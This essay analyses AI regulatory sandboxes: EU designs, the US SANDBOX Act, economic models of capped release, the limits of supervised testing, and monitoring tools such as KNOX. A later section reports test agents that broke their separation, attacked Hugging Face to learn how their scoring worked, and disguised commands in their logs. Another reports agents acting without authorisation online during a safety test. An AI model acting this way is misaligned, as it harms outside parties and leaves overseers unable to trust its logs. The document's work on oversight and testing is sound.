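A regulator could also try to attract companies by promising to be lenient, but this risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. Capture can happen without corruption. An official who has spent eight months helping a company improve its triage tool may start to hope that the tool succeeds. The sandbox also needs participants to justify its budget, and companies are more likely to apply if earlier participants had an easy time.

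The available evidence doesn't settle how common this is. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a 2020 World Bank survey in which half of the agencies running sandboxes said they had revised regulations because of what they learned. Cato counts this as a success, and it may well be one, since rules often need updating. But companies that had captured their regulators would also want rule changes, and the survey figure doesn't show whether the changes were good. The agencies were reporting on their own programmes, too.

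Separate teams would help here too, because an official who had not worked with the company could write the exit report or decide whether to suspend the test. Publishing the reports would let outsiders see whether an authority ever found anything wrong. Neither measure would help much if the government had told the whole agency to prioritize attracting companies.

Even a strict regulator can give a product more credibility than it deserves. Ahern discusses "risk-washing", in which a company uses its time in a sandbox to make a product look safer than it is. A hospital might see that a national authority had supervised the triage tool for eight months and assume the tool was safe for children, though the plan covered only adults. If buyers read it, a public exit report that clearly stated what the authority had not tested would reduce this risk.

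Some scholars want the EU to presume that products which complete a sandbox conform to the law, which would make joining more attractive. Luxembourg has planned a less formal version that would offer "an assurance of compliance" but leave certification to the independent bodies that do it now. Either approach might bring in more companies, but it would also give them more to gain from a favourable result, and so from hiding faults. The EU's refusal to grant the presumption probably deters some applicants, but it makes sense as long as authorities can meet their duties without running the product themselves.

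### Waivers and the US SANDBOX Act

In the United States, the SANDBOX Act would attract companies by suspending rules. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill in September 2025. According to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026), a company would ask the relevant federal agency to waive particular regulations for its AI product. The agency would consider, among other things, how the company planned to reduce foreseeable risks. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose decision would be final. A waiver would last up to two years, and OSTP could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years.

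According to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the bill, the waiver would take effect automatically if the agency didn't act on the application within 90 days. In return, companies would have to submit regular progress and safety reports, tell consumers about risks, report serious harm within 72 hours, and make internal documents and data available to OSTP. On paper, these duties would give the government a lot of information about the products that entered.

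Cruz argues that the scheme would not put companies above the law. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," he said at a hearing, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports the bill as a way to change policy where existing rules might hold back new uses of AI. Kraus thinks supporters have a good argument that Cruz doesn't emphasise, which is that many old rules fit AI badly. Some transport regulations, for example, assume that a person is driving. Cato points to California's permits for driverless testing, which let companies test cars on public roads under supervision before the state allowed them generally.

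*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the bill uses innovation as a pretext for broad federal deregulation. Much of the bill's design supports this view, because it goes beyond what the government would need to learn from a few supervised tests. According to Kraus, companies could seek waivers from practically any federal regulation that affected their AI product, including regulations Congress had ordered agencies to write. OSTP would also send Congress an annual list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could adopt the changes through a faster procedure that avoids the filibuster.

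The think tank's title also calls the deregulation "unfettered", which is an overstatement. The bill would not let OSTP waive federal statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue. But agencies often write the detailed rules that make a statute work, so a company could still escape much regulation.

The power to grant waivers to individual companies also creates a risk of capture. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, describes this power as a way to hand out political favours. Cato wants a federal sandbox but warns that a president could give favoured companies ten years of special treatment, and that waivers might become so valuable that competitors would feel forced to join. A coalition letter on the website of the screenwriters' union, the WGA, argues that no pilot project could need ten years.

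The larger problem for the first premise is that waivers attract the companies most hindered by a rule, which are not necessarily those with the most dangerous products. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan might apply, since some AI models make those explanations difficult, and so might a company building ships without crews. But Cato itself says that regulation has not significantly held back consumer AI, so a developer preparing to release a general chatbot may have no rule it wants waived, even if the model has worrying capabilities. If the developer did apply and the agency refused because it found a danger, OSTP could still overrule the refusal.

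The bill appears to have stalled. In May 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2750* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. There is no sign that Congress had passed it by December 2026. A similar idea has since appeared in the CLARITY Act, a Senate bill mainly about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. According to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026), 78 organisations asked senators in August to remove the act's "AI Innovation Labs", which they said would let companies test AI under relaxed oversight. Some states, including Utah, already waive rules for companies in their own AI sandboxes.

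### Choosing a country and staffing the sandbox

Marcelin warns that companies may pick the least demanding national sandbox, a practice lawyers call forum shopping. The risk is more serious because the AI Act aims to give participation in a sandbox the same legal effect throughout the EU. Suppose one country runs its own tests on a triage tool for eight months, while another holds four meetings and reads the company's results. If exit reports from both countries carry the same weight with authorities elsewhere, a company with something to hide has a good reason to choose the second country.

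Some competition between countries could be useful. Ahern points out that companies may prefer a sandbox because it is efficient, or because one office can answer questions that would otherwise involve several regulators. Neither advantage weakens the tests. But it is easier to see how quickly a sandbox processes applications than how many dangers it misses, so a government trying to attract companies may pay more attention to speed.

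Authorities also need enough skilled people. To supervise the triage tool, they would need somebody who can examine the software, an expert in emergency medicine, and lawyers who know about discrimination and data protection. The next applicant might make facial recognition software and need a largely different team. The FCA's sandbox covered a much narrower range of products, yet fintech sandboxes still took a lot of staff time. Ahern warns that companies may lose trust in a sandbox if its officials can't follow the technical details. Officials who don't know which questions to ask are also easier to mislead.

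The SANDBOX Act would have the same problem. Cato notes that the bill provides no money for the work it would give OSTP and the agencies. An agency without enough staff to study an application within 90 days would grant the waiver by default.

Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, recommend that EU countries run joint sandboxes, which the AI Act allows. The countries could share experts and computing facilities, and companies would have fewer schemes to choose between. Longo and colleagues suggest dividing the places between countries in advance or in proportion to where the applications come from. The countries would also have to provide documents in several languages and give companies fair access to equipment that might be in only one country. There are few examples to learn from, and Ahern found no sign in mid-2025 that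 any member states were planning a joint sandbox.

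## When limited release under supervision is worth its cost

If a product is safe, testing it on a small scale before full release makes people wait longer for its benefits, and a faulty test may keep it from them altogether. Economists have tried to work out when such testing is worthwhile despite these drawbacks, and which rules would make developers do it.

### A decision problem with numbers

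Suppose the triage tool would bring €100 million in benefits if safe and cause a net loss of €300 million if harmful. An authority can allow release now, ban the tool, or require a limited trial and allow release only if the tool passes. The trial catches 80% of harmful tools but fails 10% of safe ones. It costs €10 million, mostly in delayed benefits. These figures, including the trial's accuracy, are invented. The authority in this example can also refuse a release, which an EU sandbox authority cannot.

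If p is the probability that the tool is harmful, the expected values in millions of euros are:

- Release now: 100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p
- Trial first: 0.9 × 100(1 − p) − 0.2 × 300p − 10 = 80 − 150p
- Ban: 0

The trial beats immediate release when p is above 8%, and it beats a ban when p is below about 53%.

| Probability of harm | Release now | Trial first | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
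| 5% | 80 | 72.5 | 0 | Release now |
| 20% | 20 | 50 | 0 | Trial first |
| 40% | −60 | 20 | 0 | Trial first |
| 60% | −140 | −10 | 0 | Ban |

At 20%, releasing the tool immediately would do more good than harm on average but would still be a mistake because the trial is worth €30 million more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of companies adopting AI, draws on the same idea, that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before making a commitment it can't reverse.

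A trial has to be more accurate when the authority would otherwise ban a tool than when it would otherwise release it. If a tool has a 20% chance of being harmful, the authority would release it without a trial, so a trial that caught only a third of harmful tools would still be worth running. At 40%, the authority would ban the tool without a trial, and the trial has to catch more than 63% of harmful tools to be worth running. If it caught only half, a tool that passed would still have a 27% chance of being harmful, which is above the 25% at which release breaks even. The authority should then ban the tool whatever the result, so it would have no reason to pay for the trial.

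A company would do this calculation differently. Suppose it receives all the benefits but pays for only a tenth of the harm. At a 20% probability of harm, immediate release is worth €74 million to the company and the trial about €61 million. It would skip the trial even if it agreed with the authority about every probability. The government could respond by taxing harm or by limiting how many people may use the product, and two groups of economists have argued for limits.

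### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an economic model of a regulator that knows less than the developer and can't predict what the developer will learn. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at the start nobody knows which. The developer chooses how far to develop or deploy it. More use is better for society if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful, and use can only go up. Both sides learn as use grows, but the developer learns at least as much as the regulator. The developer is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because others bear part of the harm or because it is racing a competitor.

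The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid each level of use. It doesn't know what the company will learn or how much risk the company likes, so it works out the expected benefit to society of each rule under the worst combination of the two. It then picks the rule for which that figure is highest.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple rule achieves this. The company can expand use up to a cap without paying extra tax, but it may not exceed the cap. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it were running the technology itself with only its own information, and raises or lowers the cap as its evidence improves or worsens. They call this an "adaptive sandbox" and compare it to drug trials, in which a company tests a medicine on more people in each phase. For example, an authority might let the triage tool rank 1,000 patients, then raise the cap to 10,000 if the results were good.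 In the 2024 version, the company also paid a fixed entry fee. The 2025 revision no longer counts tax revenue as a benefit, so it drops the fee.

The proof begins with the case where the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than letting the regulator choose the level of use directly, so the value of direct control is the most that any rule can guarantee. The cap always does at least this well. If the company expands all the way to the cap, the outcome is what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops earlier, it must have become pessimistic about the technology, because there is no tax to discourage it. When a company that likes risk more than society does wants to stop, society would want to stop too if it had the same information, so early stopping can only improve on direct control.

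The hard cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which a company grows confident enough to continue but not confident enough for society's good. Suppose a product is worth €100 million if safe and would cause €2 billion in damage if harmful, and everyone initially thinks it is 40% likely to be harmful. In a small trial, a harmful product has a 10% chance each month of causing a visible accident. A company that would pay a tenth of the damage expects to gain from full release once the probability of harm falls below a third, which takes three months without an accident. Society expects to gain only once the probability falls below about 5%, which takes 25 months. During the 22 months in between, the company has good reason to grow more confident that the product is safe, but society should still expect a net loss from full release.

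Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard cap, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad if the harm from a bad technology grows fast enough compared with the benefits of a good one. They also show that asking the company what it believes can't improve the worst-case guarantee. A company that wants a higher cap may have excellent private evidence or may just be weakly optimistic, and the regulator can't tell which. The regulator should therefore raise the cap only in response to evidence it has seen itself. Frank disclosure can still help if the company shows its test results as well as reporting its confidence.

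Subsidising companies for expanding inside the sandbox makes things worse, because it gives them a reason to continue after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo connect this to *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a review of the first decade of fintech sandboxes. By their account, Allen describes regulators becoming "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the products they had selected. Allen also notes that the available evidence doesn't show whether anyone besides the participating firms benefits.

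The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to see how widely the company is using the technology and enforce the cap, neither of which is easy if the company can deploy abroad. The company must also lose something when a harmful technology spreads, or it will never stop early. If hospitals kept paying for a triage tool that harmed patients, its maker would expand to the cap every time, and the cap would be the only protection. The guarantee is also only that the rule gives the best worst-case outcome, so a regulator with good information about a particular company might do better on average with another rule.

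### A trial followed by a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar recommendation for a different reason in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint dated May 2026 in the repository of the Universidade Católica Portuguesa. They assume that neither the developer nor the regulator knows how harmful a product is, and that the developer is more optimistic. The two disagree honestly, with the developer hiding nothing, so both need new evidence.

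Their economic model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release the product to everyone or run a beta test with a limited group of users. In the second, everyone sees the results, and the developer can expand the release or withdraw the product. Each additional tester raises the chance of a clear result, but by less than the one before. For instance, if 10,000 testers would be certain to produce a clear result, 100 might give a 10% chance and 2,500 a 50% chance.

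The best size for the test is:

κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here N is the population, κ is the number of testers that makes a result certain, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the value of extra testers falls. Λ compares the expected gain from making later release depend on good results with the expected net harm of exposing one more person now. When α is one half, as in the example above, doubling Λ quadruples the best number of testers. Developers are optimistic and ignore most of the harm to others, so their Λ is higher than society's and they want to test on too many people. When they think the risk is low enough, they skip the test and release to everyone.

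Developers in this economic model test voluntarily if they expect to suffer enough of the harm themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of limited release to learn about risks.

Taxes don't solve the problem when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk. Suppose the government makes developers pay for all the harm they cause. If the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance of €300 million in damage, it expects the developer to owe €60 million on average. A developer that puts the chance at 2% expects to pay €6 million and releases the product anyway. The government could instead charge in advance for expected harm and adjust the charge for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A cap on the size of the release doesn't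 depend on what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend immediate release when expected harm is low. When it is high, they recommend that the regulator require a test of limited size, then either approve the product or make the developer withdraw it.

The preprint evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs, so it can't show whether the regulator is too cautious. If the developer's optimism were justified, the "optimal" rule would delay or block good products. The preprint also assumes that the developer can't hide the results and that setting up a test costs nothing. With a fixed setup cost, some products would be neither tested nor released.

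The recommendations differ mainly in how the regulator decides. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator keeps adjusting a cap and relies partly on the company to stop when it privately learns bad news. Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator makes one main decision after seeing a public result. The single decision suits a product whose risks a trial can largely settle, while the adjustable cap suits one where new risks keep appearing as more people use it.

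Both rules are compulsory for companies and require a regulator that can keep a product from the wider public. Guerreiro and colleagues write that Europe's approach "closely mirrors" the kind of regulation they recommend, but their case for a compulsory trial followed by a binding decision doesn't apply to the EU's sandboxes, which have neither.

### Harm that a small trial can't contain

In Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model, harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, so a trial on 1% of the population does 1% of the damage that a full release would. This assumption is roughly right for a triage tool, which can only harm the patients it ranks, but wrong for an AI model that can help someone make a pathogen, since a single malicious tester could start an epidemic. The assumption may also be wrong for an AI agent that can break into other companies' computers.

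In the decision problem's 40% case, a trial was worth €20 million more than a ban. If a share s of the total harm happens during the trial even when the trial catches the danger, that advantage falls to €(20 − 96s) million. A ban is therefore better once s exceeds about a fifth.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule still works if the first few users could do most of the damage, but the regulator would then give up the trial by setting the cap at or near zero, unless it already thought harm very unlikely. Without a trial, it would have to learn about the danger in some other way, such as having experts attack the model in an isolated computing environment. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this kind of testing but leave it out of their analysis for simplicity, so their case for limited release covers dangers that show up in ordinary use.

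Some harms take time to appear, no matter how many people take part in a trial. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it after six months, a three-month trial won't detect this, even with twice as many users. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend their earlier work to cover learning from the passage of time as well as from use. The best rule is then a speed limit, which caps how much a developer may expand in each period and which the regulator adjusts as it learns. Expanding slowly also gives other people time to prepare, for example by developing a vaccine. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

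### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish an AI model's weights, the numbers from training that are needed to run the model. People can copy the files and run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't withdraw the weights. Koh and Sanguanmoo give published weights as an example of irreversible technology. But their cap requires intermediate levels at which use can stop, and an authority can't stop the use of published weights at 1,000 users, for example, because the first user can send them to everyone else.

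Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which testing has no value and the regulator should either allow or forbid a product. They get this result by giving the second period no weight, so nothing learned in the first can help. That assumption fits a developer that can test a model only by publishing it. But a developer can usually run a reversible trial before publishing irreversibly, by keeping the model on its own servers, giving testers access over the internet and cutting them off if something goes wrong.

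In that situation, irreversibility makes testing more valuable. In the 20% case, if the authority could withdraw a harmful product quickly enough to limit the loss to €100 million, immediate release would be worth €60 million and a trial €58 million, so releasing the product and monitoring it would be slightly better. If nobody could withdraw the product and the loss were €300 million, the trial would be worth €50 million and immediate release only €20 million.

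A trial on the developer's servers still misses part of the danger of publishing a model's weights, because people who download them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Testers who only send the model questions won't see how it behaves after retraining. The authority would need somebody to retrain it in the same way on a secure computer before the weights are published.

Limited release can also help even if nobody learns anything from it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyses a period in which selected defenders get a model before its weights become public. Software companies, for example, could use it to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had it. The paper weighs the benefits lost each year to delay against the harm before and after release. It assumes that defenders who have not yet put the model to use are equally likely to do so in any given month.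 If they took six months on average, 39% would be ready after three months and 86% after a year, while the benefits lost to delay would keep growing. A short head start could be enough for a company that only has to update its own servers, but not for thousands of hospitals that each have to install the fix.

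## What supervised tests can show about danger

The trial in the decision problem was assumed to catch 80% of harmful tools. Nobody knows that figure for a real AI product. It depends on how hard the testers try, what access they have and what kind of danger they are looking for. A test that finds one kind of danger well may miss another completely.

### Kinds of evidence about danger

A hazard is a harm that could happen. For example, an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers by installing updates, resetting passwords and looking for faults could erase patient records or let a thief copy them. A company and an authority can identify many hazards by discussing the product before anybody runs it. Sandboxes suit this work because the company knows its product and the officials may know of accidents elsewhere.

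Capability is what the agent can do. To find out whether it can break into a protected server, testers can build a copy of the server and tell the agent to try. If it gets in, they know it can, but if it doesn't, they know only that it failed under those conditions.

An agent's tendencies are what it does without being asked. An agent that can break into a server might never do so, or might do so whenever a lost password holds up its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's ability to do a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. Testers in a sandbox can observe tendencies during supervised use, as long as the misbehaviour is fairly common.

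Testers examine safeguards by trying to get past them. This can reveal weaknesses, but testers who fail may have missed a method that works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A safeguard that works in the test may also fail in a finished product that has more permissions.

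Risk in use depends on all of this and on how many hospitals run the agent, what it can access, who might misuse it and how quickly staff would notice a problem. A live test in one hospital shows part of the risk, so the authority has to estimate the rest.

Regulators can go wrong by treating evidence about a model's capabilities as evidence about its safeguards. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. A regulator that saw only the capability results would have known why the safeguards mattered, but not whether they worked.

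EU sandboxes are best suited to observing ordinary failures. To learn whether the maintenance agent could attack other organisations' networks, an authority would need a sandbox plan that included a test unrelated to maintaining a hospital's computers.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the triage tool ranks 300 patients under supervision without a dangerous mistake. Let p be the chance of a dangerous mistake with each patient. If these patients are a random sample of future ones, and mistakes happen independently of each other, the chance of 300 clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

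(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If a tool makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 supervised uses, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 1%, or 10,000 dangerous mistakes in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 uses are too few to show that. After 3,000 uses without a dangerous mistake, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million.

The limit is approximately three divided by the number of failure-free uses. To show that the tool fails less than once in a million uses, the authority would therefore need about three million failure-free uses. At 1,000 patients a day, that trial would last more than eight years.

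Real trials provide weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. If the supervisors notice only half of the dangerous mistakes, 300 uses with none noticed are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. If all the patients came from one hospital, the result may not hold in a hospital with older patients or different equipment.

Testers are much more likely to find a fault when they have some idea where to look. Suppose the tool ranks 30% of women with heart attacks too low, and such women make up 1% of patients. The overall failure rate is then 0.3%, and a trial on 300 random patients has a 41% chance of missing the fault. If the testers instead pick the records of 20 women with heart attacks, the chance of missing it is less than 0.1%. To estimate the overall failure rate, they can multiply the rate in that group by the group's share of patients. But this method works only if someone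 thinks to test that group.

Failure rates are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. A criminal may keep trying until a safeguard fails, whereas patients don't search for the cases that a triage tool gets wrong. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

Developers that already have many users can test on far more cases than any sandbox trial could supply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses on users' conversations with an earlier model. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Software then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often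 each will occur after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

Even a simulation of one million conversations can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of it appearing in the simulation at all would be about 10%. They suggest including more of the conversations where trouble is likely and correcting the results for that choice afterwards. These simulations replay earlier conversations, which a start-up with a new product doesn't have.

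### How hard the testers try

The meaning of a failed test depends on elicitation, or how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. Suppose a model gets into a mock network in 2% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably conclude that it can't, but over 100 attempts it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Besides allowing more attempts, testers can elicit more of a model's abilities by wording the task better, giving the model tools or letting it work for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much recent progress has come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power on each answer. A test on a small budget may therefore miss what a well-funded group could do with the same model, though limited effort won't make the model seem more capable than it is.

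*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It also concludes that testing a model on its own gives a misleading picture of how it will work as an agent, inside software that lets it plan and use tools. The maker of the hospital agent might submit good scores for the underlying model that reveal little about the agent.

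Safeguards make a model's capabilities harder to measure. If a model refuses to attack a mock server, testers can't tell whether it could have succeeded. They need a version that doesn't refuse, or a way to get past the refusals. For some dangers, they also have to ask the model to do hazardous work, such as weapons development tasks. A national authority that mainly advises start-ups is unlikely to have the experts or secure facilities for this.

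Testers who write "the model could not do this" in an exit report should therefore also state how many attempts they made, what tools and budget they used, and whether the safeguards were on. They can also check their methods on an older model known to have the ability. If the methods don't bring out the ability in the older model, the new model's failure is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

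### When the test does the harm

Strong elicitation can be dangerous in itself, since testers give a capable model tools, time and a harmful goal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. According to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring software worked.

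Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents' main model was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. A regulator that examines only models intended for release would have missed it.

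Government testers face the same risk. Zhang (2026) reports in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by AISI. An authority that hosts such tests needs a secure technical sandbox, someone to watch the agents while they run, and a way to stop them immediately. An agreement with the developer to report incidents within a day would not have protected Hugging Face, because the report would have come too late.

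### What each kind of access allows

METR needed far more than chat access to work out what the agents had done. Two of its investigators and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and questioned OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back to clarify how it had put the data together, and then again to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

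A regulator with less access can still learn something, but it should draw narrower conclusions.

| Access | What the regulator can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | How the product answers ordinary users, and whether simple attacks get past its safeguards | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Logs of past use | How often known problems occur, and in what situations | Problems that the logs don't record, or that new users will cause |
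| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | What the model can do once its refusals are gone, and how easily a user could remove them | Abilities that a different training method would bring out |
| Weights | What happens under any test the regulator can afford, including ones it keeps secret from the developer | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Staff | Which problems the developer knows about, how it trained the model and what it plans to change | Whatever the staff don't know or don't mention |

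No single kind of access replaces the others. A regulator with the weights could test a model for months and still not know that the developer planned to connect it to customers' bank accounts, while an engineer could explain this in a minute. Having the weights also isn't enough to explain the model's behaviour, because researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular answer.

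The simulation study gives a rough measure of how much private logs improve forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated it with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as an outside evaluator might have to. Forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, and those based on the public collection by 2.44. Using the public data, evaluators could still identify the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Removing the models' written reasoning raised the average error for misaligned actions from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

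Logs are useful to a regulator only if they are accurate. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. The disguises were all small in scale, but a regulator that accepts a developer's logs has to trust both the developer and the system that recorded them. Asking for the model's weights reduces the need for that trust, but a developer may refuse to hand over its most valuable property because it could be stolen from the regulator.

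### A shared toolkit for sandbox tests

Many authorities have not yet decided how they will run tests. Buscemi and colleagues note that a regulator can give legal guidance by itself but needs technical experts for structured testing. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical sandboxes should supply the evidence from which authorities, and eventually lawmakers, learn how the AI Act works in practice.

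Two papers from October 2026 describe working software for such tests. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem that existing tests produce results in different formats, so an authority can't easily combine them or compare sandbox projects. The paper sets out 11 requirements for a better system. For example, the system must run on the company's own premises when data can't leave, show each person only what they are allowed to see, and keep a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

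The Configurator is an open-source program that builds a testing environment for each project. The company or its tester first fills in a questionnaire about the product, and a language model turns the answers into a standard description. The model sometimes gets the sector wrong or leaves out groups of people the product affects, so users can correct the description. The tester then picks tests from a catalogue, and the program stores all the results in one format and produces reports for different readers. The authority can attach such a report to its exit report.

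When the paper was written, the catalogue contained ten tests. Some measure language models' bias, performance in several languages or resistance to attacks on their safeguards, while others measure the accuracy of more traditional software that classifies things or predicts numbers. The paper lists no test of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

The Configurator's developers tried part of it in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that is preparing the AI Act's sandboxes. An Italian start-up had built a chatbot that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which analyse privacy risks. EUSAIR acted as the authority, and the Luxembourg research institute LIST did the technical testing. LIST ran an existing set of attacks on the chatbot's safeguards and a new test of how well it completed assessments in English, French and Italian.

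A "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. The start-up added safeguards, and a second run showed an "observable improvement". The test was useful because the company fixed a weakness before launch that it might otherwise have learned about from its customers. But a regulator can't tell from the paper's wording how many attacks still worked, and would need to know that to decide whether the chatbot was safe enough. The improvement may also not carry over to attacks the start-up hadn't seen.

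The pilot showed that the common format and the reports could work in a real sandbox project, but it tested only part of the software. LIST ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results. The pilot did not try the questionnaire, the tamper-evident record or the component that runs tests, and it produced no audit logs.

The Configurator's developers acknowledge that a company with influence over the choice of tests can make its product look good by leaving out the ones it would fail. The Configurator lists the chosen tests in its report, so an authority can see what is missing, and the authority may require a minimum set. Software can't decide what belongs in that set. Someone at the authority would still have to think to test whether the hospital agent could break into a server.

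### Testing a model that stays secret

The other design is meant to give a regulator reliable evidence about a model without revealing the model's weights. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) calls its system the first regulatory sandbox, although it is really a technical one.

KNOX relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor. The processor encrypts memory in this area, so even the server's operator can't read it. It can also produce a signed record of exactly what software it has loaded. A regulator that trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature and know that the developer hasn't swapped the software. KNOX combines Intel processors with NVIDIA graphics chips, and both offer this protection.

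Inside the protected area, KNOX splits an AI agent into a planner and an executor. Suppose a user asks the agent to collect reviews of a product, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. The system then works in four steps:

1. The planner lists the actions that the task should need, in order. From this list KNOX creates a policy that states which actions are allowed, which laws apply and when the agent must stop.
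2. The executor does the work one action at a time. It may read a review in which somebody has hidden an instruction to send the user's files elsewhere, an attack called prompt injection.
3. Before each action, a monitor compares it with the policy and blocks it if the two don't match. Sending the files wasn't in the plan, so the monitor stops it.
4. KNOX records every allowed and blocked action, and the chips sign the record. Regulators in several countries can check it later without seeing the model.

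The record uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. Each entry's fingerprint includes the previous one:

c(i) = H(c(i − 1), i, m(i))

Here H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, i is the entry's number and m(i) is the fingerprint of its contents. If a developer deletes or edits an entry, the final fingerprint no longer matches the one the chips signed. The record also contains a fingerprint of the model's weights, so a regulator can check which model produced the results.

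For most actions, the monitor only checks for an exact match. Deciding whether an action complies with the law takes judgement, so KNOX uses another language model for that. The tests covered the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. For instance, a hospital's agent might be allowed to send a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment, but not to a marketing company.

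Duddu and colleagues tested three small models as executors, using 400 short scenarios and imitations of 40 services such as Gmail and Slack. The monitor blocked every unplanned action and obeyed every order to stop. Judging legality was harder:

| Executor model | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
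| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one in five unlawful disclosures got through. The perfect scores also call for caution, because the test contained only 75 scenarios with an unlawful disclosure. By the calculation for rare harm, a system that succeeds in all 75 could still have a failure rate of about 4%.

Another experiment tested unauthorised requests to the operating system, including some made from inside a tool, where the monitor can't detect them. The monitor alone stopped 74 of 100 cases, and restrictions built into the operating system stopped the rest. The checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from using protected chips, which was under 7% in earlier measurements.

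KNOX shows that a regulator could get trustworthy records without receiving the weights, which matters for companies that would otherwise refuse to take part. The evidence is still preliminary. The experiments used only publicly available models, so nobody has yet used KNOX on a model that a developer wanted to keep secret. The chips' signature doesn't directly prove that the operating system's restrictions were switched on, and the design doesn't cover attackers with physical access to the machine.

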